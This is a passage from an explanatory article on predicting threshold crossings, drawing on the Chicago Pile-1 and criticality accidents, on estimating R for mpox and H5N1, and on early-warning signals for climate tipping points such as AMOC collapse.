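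In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago used this method to approach a threshold that nobody had crossed. They built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a court under the stands of a sports field. Theory had given them a rough idea of the size they needed. From 16 November they stacked layers of graphite blocks, many of which contained lumps of uranium. Graphite slows neutrons much as water does but absorbs far fewer, which allows a chain reaction in natural uranium. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, which supplied the first neutrons.

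Strips of cadmium kept the pile safely subcritical during construction. As the pile grew, the physicists regularly removed cadmium, counted neutrons near the centre and put the strips back. They plotted the inverse of the count, corrected for the growing size of the pile, against the number of layers. From the plot, they predicted that the pile would go critical at about the 57th layer, and the crew stopped there on the night of 1 December with cadmium in place.

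The next day Fermi had the last cadmium rod pulled out a little at a time. After each step the count rose and levelled off, and he checked the new level against his prediction. In the afternoon it kept rising without levelling off, which meant that k had passed one. He let the reaction run for some minutes at about half a watt and then shut it down. No one had built such a pile before, so there was no base rate for self-sustaining chain reactions in them, but the physicists knew which layer would make one possible.

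The accident record therefore gave no warning in these cases, while neutron counts could give a precise one. Other measurements could also help. In 1978 a leaking valve at a fuel-processing plant in Idaho gradually diluted a solution that was supposed to keep uranium from building up in a column. The amount of uranium in the column rose from less than 1 kg to about 10 kg before the column went critical on 17 October. The alarm that should have detected the dilution did not work, and the chart recorder that could have revealed the leak had run out of paper on 29 September.

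### When the plot misleads

The plot used to estimate critical mass can be wrong if the counter is badly placed. Suppose a counter sits so close to the source that 900 of its first 1,000 counts come straight from the source, and only the other 100 increase as uranium is added. If the true critical mass is 100 units, readings at 0 and 50 units would give an estimate of 550. Readings at 50 and 90 would still give 145. These overestimates are dangerous, and they shrink only when the vessel is nearly critical, so careful operators use several counters in different places and add less uranium at each step than the plot allows.

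The neutron level takes longer to settle the closer k is to one. In 1951 an experimenter at Hanford, Washington, was pulling a cadmium rod in steps out of a sphere of plutonium solution. The pauses between steps were too short, and the sphere went past critical. When there is hardly any neutron source, a vessel can be above its threshold before a chain starts. French experimenters who deliberately caused bursts in uranium solutions got larger first bursts without a neutron source, because k had more time to climb before a chain took hold.

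A plot against mass applies only while shape and surroundings stay the same. After an earlier accident, the Soviet plant at Mayak set up an experiment to measure critical masses by this method. On 2 January 1958 the team finished a measurement from behind a shield and drained part of the solution into small bottles. They judged the rest to be far below critical. To save time, three of them unbolted the tank and lifted it to pour out the remainder. The remaining solution was less than a fifth as deep as it was wide, and McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a sphere of it would have needed only about a quarter as much uranium to become critical. Tilting the tank made the liquid more compact, and the three bodies around it reflected neutrons, so the solution went critical. All three died within six days. A colleague 2.5 metres away later lost her sight.

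The method also depends on approaching the threshold in steps. At Wood River Junction a single bottle took the tank from almost no uranium to more than a critical mass, so there was no earlier rise to plot. There was a rise to plot at Los Alamos in 1952, where a team stacking uranium metal plates by remote control had already assembled nine and then ten. Two people independently made the same mistake in calculating whether an eleventh was safe, and nobody drew the graph that the rules required, which would have shown clearly that eleven were too many. The team added the eleventh plate, and the resulting burst of radiation injured nobody because everyone was at a distance.

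Some instruments measure the wrong quantity for detecting an approach to criticality. Before the 1957 accident at Mayak, staff regularly checked a glovebox from outside for uranium build-up with portable gamma-ray detectors, and reported nothing unusual. More than 3 kg of uranium-235 had collected in a vessel inside. The gamma-ray signal depends on the amount of uranium and the material shielding it, and doesn't increase in proportion to 1/(1 − k) as the vessel nears criticality.

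## Epidemics and the reproduction number

Epidemiologists face a harder version of the problem that Fermi's group solved with neutron counters. The reproduction number, R, depends on how people live as well as on the germ, and nobody can raise it in small steps to see what happens, as Fermi's group did with neutron multiplication by building its reactor one layer at a time.

Epidemiologists use two versions of R. The basic reproduction number, R0, assumes that everyone else is susceptible. The effective reproduction number is the average in a real population, with whatever immunity and habits it has at the time. A rough formula is

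effective R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious × susceptible share of the population

With ten contacts a day, a 4% chance of infection per contact, five infectious days and nobody immune, R is 2. It falls to 1 when half the population is immune, and any further immunity makes the outbreak shrink, in line with the threshold theorem that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Halving contacts instead also lowers R to 1. A mutation that raises the chance of infection per contact from 4% to 6% raises R from 2 to 3. An R of 0.3 therefore describes one pathogen in one population at one time, and it can change while the pathogen stays the same.

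### Outbreaks that fail above the threshold

Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from a single case dies out by chance. If that case infects n people, all n of their chains have to die out, which has probability q^n. Averaging over n gives an equation for q. When n follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the equation is

q = exp(R(q − 1))

One way to solve it is to start with q = 0 and repeatedly substitute the result into the right-hand side. For R = 2 this gives 0.14, 0.18, 0.19, approaching about 0.20. The first three values are the probabilities that the outbreak ends within one, two and three generations. For R = 1.5, q is about 0.42, and when R is one or less the only solution is q = 1.

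The 1/R0 rule from the uranium comparison gives higher figures, 0.50 and 0.67, because it assumes that some cases infect many more people than others do. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, examined contact tracing for eight diseases and found that infectiousness is often even more unequal than that. A few people, known as superspreaders, cause most infections, and many cases infect nobody. The usual model for this is a negative binomial distribution, which has the mean R and a second number, the dispersion parameter. Epidemiologists call it k, but the letter d avoids confusion with nuclear fission. A smaller d means more inequality. The equation becomes

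q = (1 + R(1 − q)/d)^(−d)

*Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites a d of 0.16 for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003. The last column of the table uses that value.

| R | Dies out, Poisson | Dies out, 1/R rule (d = 1) | Dies out, d = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% | 76% |

If R is 2 and d is 0.16, there is a 41% chance that five separate introductions will all fail, and on average about five will fail before one takes hold. If R is below one, all five are certain to fail. Five failures therefore shift the odds toward a subcritical pathogen by a factor of only about 2.4. Under the Poisson assumption, five failures would have a probability of about 1 in 3,000 at R = 2, so an observer could reasonably rule that value out. How strongly a run of failures favors a subcritical pathogen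 depends on how unequal transmission is, which can't be determined from a record of only whether each introduction failed.

This happened with COVID-19 in early 2020, when some countries saw much less local spread than others. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a chain model to the numbers of imported and local cases in each country. It estimated d at about 0.1 for an R0 of 2.5, which means roughly 10% of cases may have caused 80% of infections. At those values, a single imported case fails to start a sustained outbreak 86% of the time, and ten imported cases all fail about 22% of the time.

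The failed outbreaks of a supercritical pathogen look like the outbreaks of a subcritical one. Under the Poisson assumption, the chains that die out when R is 2 have the same size distribution as chains with an R of about 0.41. An epidemiologist who saw only a few such chains would estimate an R well below one, too low by a factor of about five. Observing many introductions protects against this error, because a supercritical pathogen will eventually cause a large outbreak if it is introduced often enough.

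### Estimating R from small clusters

When R is below one, the average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, so R equals 1 minus the inverse of the average chain size. This is also the share of cases who caught the disease from another person. Epidemiologists can therefore estimate R without knowing who infected whom, which is useful because tracing contacts in remote areas is slow and expensive. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith show in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (2013) that chain sizes and complete contact tracing give the same best estimate of R.

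Their data come from mpox, formerly called monkeypox, a relative of smallpox that people catch from infected animals or from each other. Between 1980 and 1984, surveillance teams in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), recorded 209 cases in 125 clusters. In 19 of the clusters, more than one person had caught the virus from an animal. These clusters contained 22 extra first cases, which makes 147 chains in total. The estimate is then

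R = 1 − 147/209 = 62/209 ≈ 0.30

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith give a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42 for R, and they estimate d from the shape of the distribution. If everyone with mpox had been equally infectious, about 74% of chains would have ended with the first case. The actual share was between 78% and 82%, depending on how the ambiguous clusters are divided, and there were also more large chains than equal infectiousness would produce. The best estimate of d is 0.36, with an interval of 0.14 to 2.57. The data therefore give a fairly precise estimate of R but only a rough one of how unequal infectiousness was.

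The interval for R accounts for chance but not for errors in the data. Treating each of the 125 clusters as a single chain would give 84/209, or 0.40, because some people infected by animals would be counted as infected by people. Missed cases can bias the estimate in either direction. If surveillance misses cases at random, chains look shorter and R looks lower. If teams find a few cases and then search thoroughly around them, they record large chains in full but miss many single cases, so R looks higher. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith find the method fairly reliable when teams detect at least 80% of cases, which they think was probably true in Zaire but is unlikely in many other programmes.

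The estimate is much stronger evidence that R was below one than the sizes of a few chains would be. With d at 0.36 and R at 1.2, a single introduction would die out about 91% of the time, but the chance of 147 in a row dying out would be less than one in a million. A base rate works here because the introductions were repeated trials under roughly the same conditions.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also calculate how large a single chain must be to cause concern. If R and d had stayed at their 1980s values, the largest of 100 chains would have fewer than 17 cases 95% of the time and fewer than 31 cases 99.9% of the time. Assuming that people differ less in infectiousness would lower these limits to 10 and 16 and cause many false alarms.

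### Mpox from village clusters to a global outbreak

The estimate of 0.30 depended on immunity from smallpox vaccination, which also protects against mpox. Hutin, Williams and colleagues (2001) report in *Outbreak of human monkeypox, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996 to 1997* that the country had stopped vaccinating by 1983, after smallpox was eradicated. By 2010, only 24.5% of its people had a vaccination scar, according to *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans*.

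Waning immunity alone was unlikely to push the virus across the threshold in the villages of the 1980s. It could have raised R from 0.30 to 1 only if immunity had been blocking 70% of infections at the time and then disappeared completely. Hutin and colleagues studied 88 cases in 12 villages in 1996 and 1997, when many more people were susceptible, and still judged that the virus spread too poorly to sustain itself. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith concluded that endemic spread would need significant demographic change or a virus better adapted to people.

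Cases were rising nonetheless. In 2010 the epidemiologist Anne Rimoin and colleagues reported that mpox incidence in the DRC between 2005 and 2007 was 20 times what surveillance had found between 1981 and 1986. *A systematic review of the epidemiology of human monkeypox outbreaks* notes that the incidence of other diseases there had not changed, which makes population growth a poor explanation.

A rise in cases doesn't necessarily mean that R has risen, because total cases equal the number of infections from animals multiplied by the average chain size. If R had stayed at 0.30, far below the threshold, a 20-fold rise would mean 20 times as many infections from animals. If the number of infections from animals had stayed the same, chains would have had to average about 28 cases, which requires an R of about 0.96, almost at the threshold. Chain sizes would have distinguished between these explanations,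 which is why Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith recommended monitoring them.

*Emergence of Monkeypox* described the disease returning to some African countries after several decades, and an outbreak in Nigeria with 80 confirmed cases, the largest documented in West Africa. A February 2022 review, *The changing epidemiology of human monkeypox*, counted 3 confirmed or probable cases in Nigeria in the 1970s and 181 between 2017 and 2019. Because cases had surged similarly in the DRC, the review argued that better reporting could not fully explain the increase.

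Three months later, doctors in Europe began to find mpox in people who had not been to Africa. *Is mpox here to stay?*, a news brief from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reports that the outbreak has infected 100,000 people in 122 countries, 115 of which had never reported mpox before. The United States confirmed about 30,000 cases in 2022 alone. According to *Global Outbreak of Human Monkeypox in 2022*, the virus had reached that country in 2003 through pet prairie dogs that caught it from rodents imported from Ghana. Investigators identified 81 cases in that outbreak and attributed none to spread between people.

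The largest change was that the virus reached sexual networks of men who have sex with men, in which a few people have many partners. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* uses this outbreak as an example of superspreading by people who are both more likely to catch an infection and more likely to pass it on. That combination makes R much higher than an estimate based on the average number of contacts.

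Suppose that 95% of people in a network have one contact during an infectious period and 5% have twenty, and that each contact transmits the virus 15% of the time. The average is 1.95 contacts, and if everyone had that number, R would be about 0.29. But the virus reaches people in proportion to their contacts, so the people with twenty contacts make up about half of those it reaches. R is therefore the 15% transmission probability multiplied by the average squared number of contacts divided by the average number of contacts. That ratio is 10.7, so R is about 1.6. The same virus is well below the epidemic threshold if everyone has the average number of contacts, but well above it in this network.

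The same feature can make an outbreak shrink quickly. If everyone with twenty contacts became immune, through infection or vaccination, R in this example would fall to about 0.07. Real networks are less extreme because people change partners and new people join, but the example shows how an outbreak can grow fast and then shrink while most people are still susceptible.

The small outbreaks in Africa gave fair warning that mpox was becoming more common, that immunity was falling and that the virus was reaching new places. They could not show what R would be in a sexual network that the virus had not entered. The Zaire estimate also came mostly from Central African virus, whereas the 2022 outbreak came from clade IIb, a branch of the West African clade. An epidemiologist in 2013 could have calculated R for such a network, given data on its contacts and on how easily the virus spreads during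 sex, but the data from village clusters did not include how easily it spreads during sex.

By 2026 mpox was still spreading, but it was no longer growing at its 2022 rate. *WHO says Africa accounts for 75% of mpox cases* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its second international mpox emergency in September 2025 and had counted 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths from January 2022 to July 2026. CIDRAP describes a US government study that found persistent low-level spread and a likely move toward endemic circulation, in which effective R stays close to one for a long time.

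Clade Ib, a newer branch that scientists identified in the eastern DRC in 2023, now spreads locally in nine European countries, according to allAfrica's *11 African Countries Record 1,153 Mpox Cases in Six Weeks* (2026). A leading clinic in Rio de Janeiro first detected clade Ib in March 2026, but diagnoses did not jump until September. NDTV's *Mpox Cases Are On The Rise Again In Brazil* (2026) reports that the city had more than 22 times as many cases from October to late November as in the same period of 2025. Several failed introductions, or one slow chain of transmission with R just above one, could explain the six-month delay. Case counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing virus genomes might.

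### Evolution across the threshold

A pathogen can also cross the threshold by mutating, and its chance of doing so depends on R even while R is below one. In 2003 the biologist Rustom Antia and colleagues modelled a poorly transmissible pathogen that enters the human population repeatedly and may mutate before each chain ends. Longer chains give it more opportunities. If each case has a small probability u of starting a mutant strain, and the mutant's own chain survives with probability s, the chance that one introduction leads to an epidemic is roughly

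u × s/(1 − R)

Suppose that u is 1 in 1,000 and the mutant has an R of 1.5, so that s is 58% under the Poisson assumption. An introduction with an R of 0.3 then starts an epidemic about once in 1,200 times, and one with an R of 0.9 does so about once in 170 times. An epidemic requires the mutation in either case, but a rise in R from 0.3 to 0.9, through falling immunity or closer contact, makes one seven times as likely. A rise in R is therefore a danger sign even below the threshold.

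*Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* finds that if the pathogen needs two mutations, the probability of emergence rises more than proportionally with the intermediate strain's R and with the mutation rate. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, model contacts separately from transmissibility and find that the riskiest kind of contact network depends on how transmissible the pathogen is when it arrives.

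Case numbers can be misleading during this process. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* simulates a pathogen with an R0 of 0.25, which needs a fourfold gain in fitness to reach the threshold. Infections fall almost to zero, as they would for any subcritical disease, and then a mutant strain that has passed the threshold takes off. The simulation uses a high mutation rate, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

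Viruses can also change in larger steps when two related strains infect the same person and exchange genetic material. WHO's *Mpox* (2026) reports two cases of a virus that combines parts of clades Ib and IIb, one detected in the United Kingdom and one in India. Two cases are too few to estimate its R.

### H5N1 bird flu in people

H5N1, a bird flu virus, has infected people many times without causing an epidemic. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) reports 1,005 human cases worldwide, in 25 countries, between January 2003 and early October 2026. Cambodia has had 40 cases since early 2023, according to Avian Flu Diary's *Cambodian MOH Announces 6th Human H5N1 Case of 2026* (2026). Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith list H5N1 among the viruses that can pass between people in short chains.

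In the United States the virus spread to dairy cattle in 2024, exposing many more farm workers to it. Semana's *Alerta por primera muerte humana por gripe aviar (H5N1)* (2026) reports 75 human cases of bird flu in the country between then and 20 November 2026. They include three dairy workers in Washington state who fell ill that autumn. One of them, a man with existing illnesses, died on 1 November, the first known human death linked to infected cattle. ČT24's *USA hlásí mrtvého s ptačí chřipkou. Nakazil se od dobytka* reports that US health officials found no mutations in his virus that would help it spread more easily. Nobody has found person-to-person spread of any bird flu strain in the country, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Bird Flu Current Situation and Data*.

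Those 75 cases give a rough upper limit on R. If each case infects a Poisson number of people, the chance that none of the 75 infects anybody is exp(−75R), which falls to 5% when R is 0.04. Allowing for superspreading, with d = 0.1, raises the limit only to 0.05. Both limits assume that investigators would have noticed any infected contacts. Mild cases are easy to miss, but R would have to be many times higher than these limits to come near the threshold.

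The limit applies to the virus as it is now. The worldwide record also provides some evidence about mutation, since none of the 1,005 known cases has produced an epidemic strain. By the rule of three, the chance that a known case will do so is below about 0.3%. But most of those cases involved poultry, and a virus that circulates in cattle may mutate differently. The Washington health department also warns that a person who catches bird flu and seasonal flu together could be the source of a new strain that spreads easily between people. We can infer almost nothing about such an event from the present R of H5N1.

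A cluster would be the most informative early sign. With R at 0.04, only about 1 chain in 440 reaches three cases, while with R at 0.5 about 1 in 5 does, so one confirmed chain of three people would be about 90 times as likely at the higher value. Investigators would first have to exclude a shared animal source. Mistaking infections from a shared source for human-to-human transmission raises the Zaire estimate from 0.30 to 0.40. The three people infected in Washington all worked with dairy cattle, and their viruses closely matched those from cows, so they probably count as three separate chains of one case each.

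## Tipping points and the warning signs that precede some of them

Chains of fissions or infections give an observer something to count while a system is still below its threshold. An ocean current or a forest has no such chains. It rests in a stable state, and its threshold is the point at which that state disappears. The simplest way for this to happen is a fold bifurcation, which is the flattening valley that Hastings and colleagues describe. One equation captures it:

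dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state variable, m is the control parameter, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. When m is positive, x can rest at two values, √m and −√m. The system returns to √m after a small push, because x falls when it is just above √m and rises when it is just below. A small push away from −√m grows, and a system that ends up below −√m keeps falling, so −√m is the threshold. As m shrinks, the two values move closer, and at m = 0 they meet and vanish. Once m is negative, x falls from any starting point until it reaches some other stable state, which this equation leaves out. Raising m slightly above zero again may not bring the system back.

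### Critical slowing down

To find how fast the system recovers from a push, write x as √m + y, where y is a small disturbance. Then

dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

When the disturbance y is small, the y² term is negligible and the disturbance shrinks at the rate 2√m. When m is 1, the rate is 2 and the disturbance halves in 0.35 time units. When m is 0.04, the rate is 0.4 and halving takes 1.7 time units. The recovery rate reaches zero exactly where the stable state vanishes. Scientists call this slowing of recovery near the threshold critical slowing down.

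Nobody can push an ocean current and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas for a system with recovery rate κ under random pushes of strength σ. The variance of the system's state is σ²/(2κ). The correlation between consecutive measurements taken Δt apart, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−κΔt). Slower recovery raises both because some of the effect of one push remains when the next arrives. The measurements in the table are one time unit apart.

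| m | Stable state, √m | Same state on a scale that adds 15 | Recovery rate | Variance relative to m = 1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance rises fivefold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.67. The average of x also falls, from 1 to 0.2, but this looks like a clear warning only because the fold is at zero on the x scale. An oceanographer doesn't know where the fold is. On a scale that adds 15 to x, the average falls from 16.0 to 15.2, a 5% decline that could just as well be a harmless adjustment. The autocorrelation and the relative rise in variance are the same on both scales.

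The recovery rate can suggest when a system will tip. Its square is 4m, where m is the distance from the tipping point, so if m falls steadily, the square falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the stable state vanishes. The inverse neutron count similarly reaches zero when a vessel becomes critical. If m starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 a year, the square is 4 at the start, 3 after 25 years and 2 after 50, and extending the line to zero gives year 100.

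These estimates are much less precise than neutron counts. With 50 yearly measurements, an autocorrelation of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.14, and one of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.13. An observer would struggle to distinguish a system at m = 1 from one at m = 0.25, even though the second has covered three quarters of the distance to its threshold.

### The forecast of an Atlantic collapse

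The best-known attempt to estimate the date of a climate threshold in this way concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Warm, salty surface water flows north through the Atlantic, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. According to RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, the AMOC carries heat to the northern Atlantic at a rate of a quadrillion watts. Oceanographers measure its strength in sverdrups (Sv), or millions of cubic metres of water per second.

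The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) may have a fold because it helps maintain itself, an idea that dates to a simple 1961 model. The current carries salt north, the salt makes the water dense enough to sink, and the sinking keeps the current going. Fresh water from rain or melting ice makes the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks, the current brings less salt, and the surface water becomes lighter still. Here the inflow of fresh water is the control parameter and the strength of the current is the state variable.

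In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. Instruments have measured the whole current continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in. The variance and autocorrelation of this record had risen. They assumed that the AMOC was approaching a fold at a steady pace, estimated the recovery rate and extrapolated it to zero. They estimated that the collapse would occur around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

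Critics accepted the mathematics of the fold but doubted that the data could support a tipping date. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, repeated the extrapolation with different data and assumptions and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, argued that systems can recover more slowly from disturbances without approaching a tipping point. They ran a simple model of the AMOC twice while slowly adding fresh water. In one run the salt feedback was strong, and the current collapsed abruptly. In the other it was weak, and the current changed smoothly and reversibly. Variance and autocorrelation, which are used as warning signs of tipping points, rose significantly in both runs.

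Changes in how people collect data can produce the same signals. One widely used ocean data set fills gaps in early decades with the average for 1971 to 2000, which makes the early ocean look less variable than it was. Variance then appears to rise as real measurements replace the averages. Averaging over a growing number of records lowers variance but raises autocorrelation. A temporary shock can also produce misleading signals. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which includes a huge volcanic eruption in Indonesia in 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%, but the overall pattern was not significant after they accounted for neighbouring places varying together.

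### How well the signals perform in tests

Rietkerk and colleagues recommend using Bayes' rule to judge whether a warning signal means a tipping point is approaching. Most studies check only whether random variation could explain a rise in variance, which leaves out every other explanation, including a smooth change with no tipping point. Rietkerk and colleagues compare the signal to a car alarm. A burglary will probably set it off, but passing trucks and thunder do so more often, so most alarms don't mean a burglary.

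Rietkerk and colleagues give an example in which a warning indicator has risen with a Kendall's tau of 0.3. Kendall's tau measures how consistently a series rises, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this value was statistically significant when compared with random variation alone. They ran a simple model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) many times, with and without an approaching tipping point, and a trend of that size was about five times as likely without one (a likelihood ratio of 0.191). If experts had previously thought tipping was half as likely as no tipping, a probability of 33%, the signal would lower that probability to 8.7%. The numbers are illustrative, and Rietkerk and colleagues say that nobody should infer anything about the real ocean from them, but the example shows that a statistically significant "warning" can be evidence against a tipping point.

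In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead tipping can be predicted by extrapolating the recovery rate. They simulated a system with a known fold at a control parameter of 2. In each of 1,000 runs, the parameter rose either to 1, which is safe, or to 3, past the fold. At various moments they fitted a straight line to the squared recovery rate and extended it to a chosen horizon. They scored the forecasts by the probability that a run about to tip was rated as more at risk than one that wasn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The forecasts were good shortly before the threshold and over short horizons, but much worse further away, even in this simple system with a known fold.

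The same method gave a false alarm when the parameter approached the threshold and then turned back. The recovery rate was falling, and the line extended that trend correctly, but the trend did not last. Such a forecast therefore depends partly on predicting the control parameter, which for the climate means predicting human emissions.

Ashwin and colleagues also studied what they call an accelerating cascade, in which a slow system pushes a faster one. The slow system may show warning signs as it nears its threshold. The faster one can stay well below its own threshold until the slow one tips, and then tip during that transition. Suppose a forest depends on rainfall controlled by an ocean current that takes a century to collapse. The forest's fluctuations might give no useful warning until the collapse had begun, even if the current had been weakening for a thousand years.

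The climate is also changing quickly, which can make warning signs less reliable. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, measured how slow the change has to be for the signs to be useful. They divided a system's response time by the time over which its control parameter changes. For each ratio, they simulated 5,000 runs that approached a fold, stopped them before they tipped, and compared them with runs in which the parameter stayed fixed. Temporal variance and autocorrelation were useful only when the ratio was below about 0.1, meaning the system responded at least ten times as fast as the parameter changed.

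They also give rough ratios for parts of the climate, assuming that warming changes conditions over about 50 years.

| Part of the climate | Ratio | Time it takes to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon rainforest | 1 to 4 | 50 to 200 years |
| AMOC | 0.3 to 6 | 15 to 300 years |
| Permafrost in the far north | 0.2 to 6 | 10 to 300 years |
| Ice sheet of West Antarctica | 10 to 260 | 500 to 13,000 years |
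| Ice sheet of Greenland | 20 to 300 | 1,000 to 15,000 years |

None of the five is below 0.1. This counts against the 2023 forecast even if the AMOC has a fold, because the method assumes that the current stays close to its resting state while conditions change.

Clarke and colleagues found a partial remedy in comparing many places at one moment instead of one place over many years. Variance across space retained some predictive skill up to a ratio of about 1. The method works only if different places fluctuate independently enough to act as separate copies of the system. Forests may be patchy enough for this, but an ocean current such as the AMOC tends to vary as a whole, so both methods may fail for it. Clarke and colleagues modeled a single line of ten points with simple noise, so the limits of 0.1 and 1 are approximate.

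It is also easy to monitor the wrong variable. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, explain that only one combination of variables may slow down near a threshold, while another measurement of the same system may show nothing or the opposite trend. At Mayak, the gamma-ray detectors outside the glovebox similarly missed the approach to criticality. Lohmann and Gottwald developed a way to find the right combination from data, and it gave a strong signal in a global ocean model in which the AMOC tips. In the real ocean, the method has only recent records to work with. Seasons further complicate the choice of variable. Suerhoff and colleagues simulated a system that jumps between two states in every cycle, and found that the timing of the jumps warned of a breakdown better than variance or autocorrelation did.

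The most direct test of early warning indicators uses full climate models known to tip. Christiansen and Yang (2026), in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, applied the usual indicators to simulations of the AMOC, the subpolar North Atlantic and sea ice. The results generally depended on choices such as how much to smooth the data and which period to treat as normal. Some indicators changed significantly only after the tipping point had passed. Forecasters have to make these choices without knowing the date of a collapse, so they can't pick the settings that reveal it, as an analyst can in hindsight.

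### Weakening or collapse

In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded with medium confidence that an abrupt AMOC collapse before 2100 had a low likelihood, though climate models agree that the current will weaken. Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* cites earlier research suggesting that the AMOC is already at its weakest in more than 1,000 years. That comparison relies on indirect evidence, since direct measurements cover only about two decades. RealClimate reports that concern among experts has risen sharply in recent years, partly because of observations in the northern Atlantic and new simulations.

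A weak current may be on its way to collapse or to recovery, and you can't tell which from its strength alone. Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, demonstrated this in a global ocean model that has a strong state of about 21 Sv and a collapsed state of about 0 Sv under the same conditions. They repeatedly averaged the two states to find pairs of similar oceans that would end up in opposite states. The first pair started at 7.6 and 7.2 Sv. Both currents fell below 4 Sv within five years, but one eventually recovered and the other collapsed. Between them they found an unstable resting state of about 3.2 Sv, which corresponds to −√m in the fold equation.

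One proposed indicator is the surface buoyancy flux, which measures whether heat and fresh water crossing the sea surface are making the water lighter or heavier. In the model, the two effects almost cancelled over the northern North Atlantic near the unstable state. The current recovered when the surface water lost buoyancy overall and collapsed when it gained buoyancy. Unlike variance, this indicator is physically linked to the mechanism of collapse. However, it shows only when a collapse is starting, not how close the threshold is beforehand. The model also keeps sea ice and most of the atmosphere fixed, so it leaves out responses that might strengthen or weaken the current.

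Other models have no such boundary. UA.News' *Model found no point of no return for AMOC collapse* summarises a Danish Meteorological Institute study that simulated about 7°C of warming. The current weakened gradually from about 17 to 6 Sv and began to recover as soon as the warming reversed, although full recovery could take centuries. This result also comes from a single model. Rietkerk and colleagues note that tipping of the AMOC is common in simple models and rare in the most complex ones. The complex models may include real stabilising processes, but they may also be too stable. The first question is therefore whether warming leads the AMOC to a fold at all, which the rise in variance since 1870 can't settle.

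### Tipping by chance

A system can also leave its stable state when the control parameter stays the same. In the fold equation, a run of random pushes in one direction may carry x from √m past −√m. This is noise-induced tipping. The average wait for it is approximately

(π/√m) × exp(8m^(3/2)/(3σ²))

When the distance to the threshold, m, is 0.25 and the noise level, σ, is 0.2, the system takes about 26,000 time units on average to tip. Raising σ to 0.3 shortens the wait to about 250. While m and σ stay constant, the variance and autocorrelation show no trend, and the chance of tipping in the next hundred time units is the same as it was in the last hundred. If only σ rises, the variance rises, but the autocorrelation stays at 0.37 because the recovery rate has not changed.

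The main climate example comes from the last ice age, when Greenland warmed by roughly 8 to 16°C within decades about 25 times. Many researchers link these jumps, called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, to the AMOC switching between weak and strong states. *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, a 2010 paper by Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen, found no rise in variance or autocorrelation before the jumps in a Greenland ice core and concluded that noise had triggered them. Ditlevsen's 2023 forecast relied on the same two indicators, but in that case he believed greenhouse warming was pushing the AMOC toward a fold.

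Niklas Boers reopened the question in 2018 with a higher-resolution ice-core record. He found that decade-scale fluctuations had grown before a significant number of the jumps, which suggests that some of them involved a loss of stability, though their cause remains disputed. All such searches begin with known jumps, which can bias the results. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) that a system that tips by chance will often have drifted toward the boundary between states beforehand, so a search that looks only at records ending in a jump can find warnings where no threshold was approaching. A fair test would also count how often the same signals appear in quiet stretches of the ice core.

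Fluctuations give no warning of noise-induced tipping, but a count of past events is a good guide to its frequency, because each century has the same chance of a jump if conditions stay constant. This is the reverse of the usual case. The last ice age had about 25 jumps in roughly 100,000 years, or one every 4,000 years. None has happened since it ended about 11,700 years ago. At the ice-age rate, a gap this long would have only about a 5% chance, so the rate has probably fallen. The count can't be used to estimate the rate in a climate warmer than any in the last 11,700 years.

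### Tipping by speed

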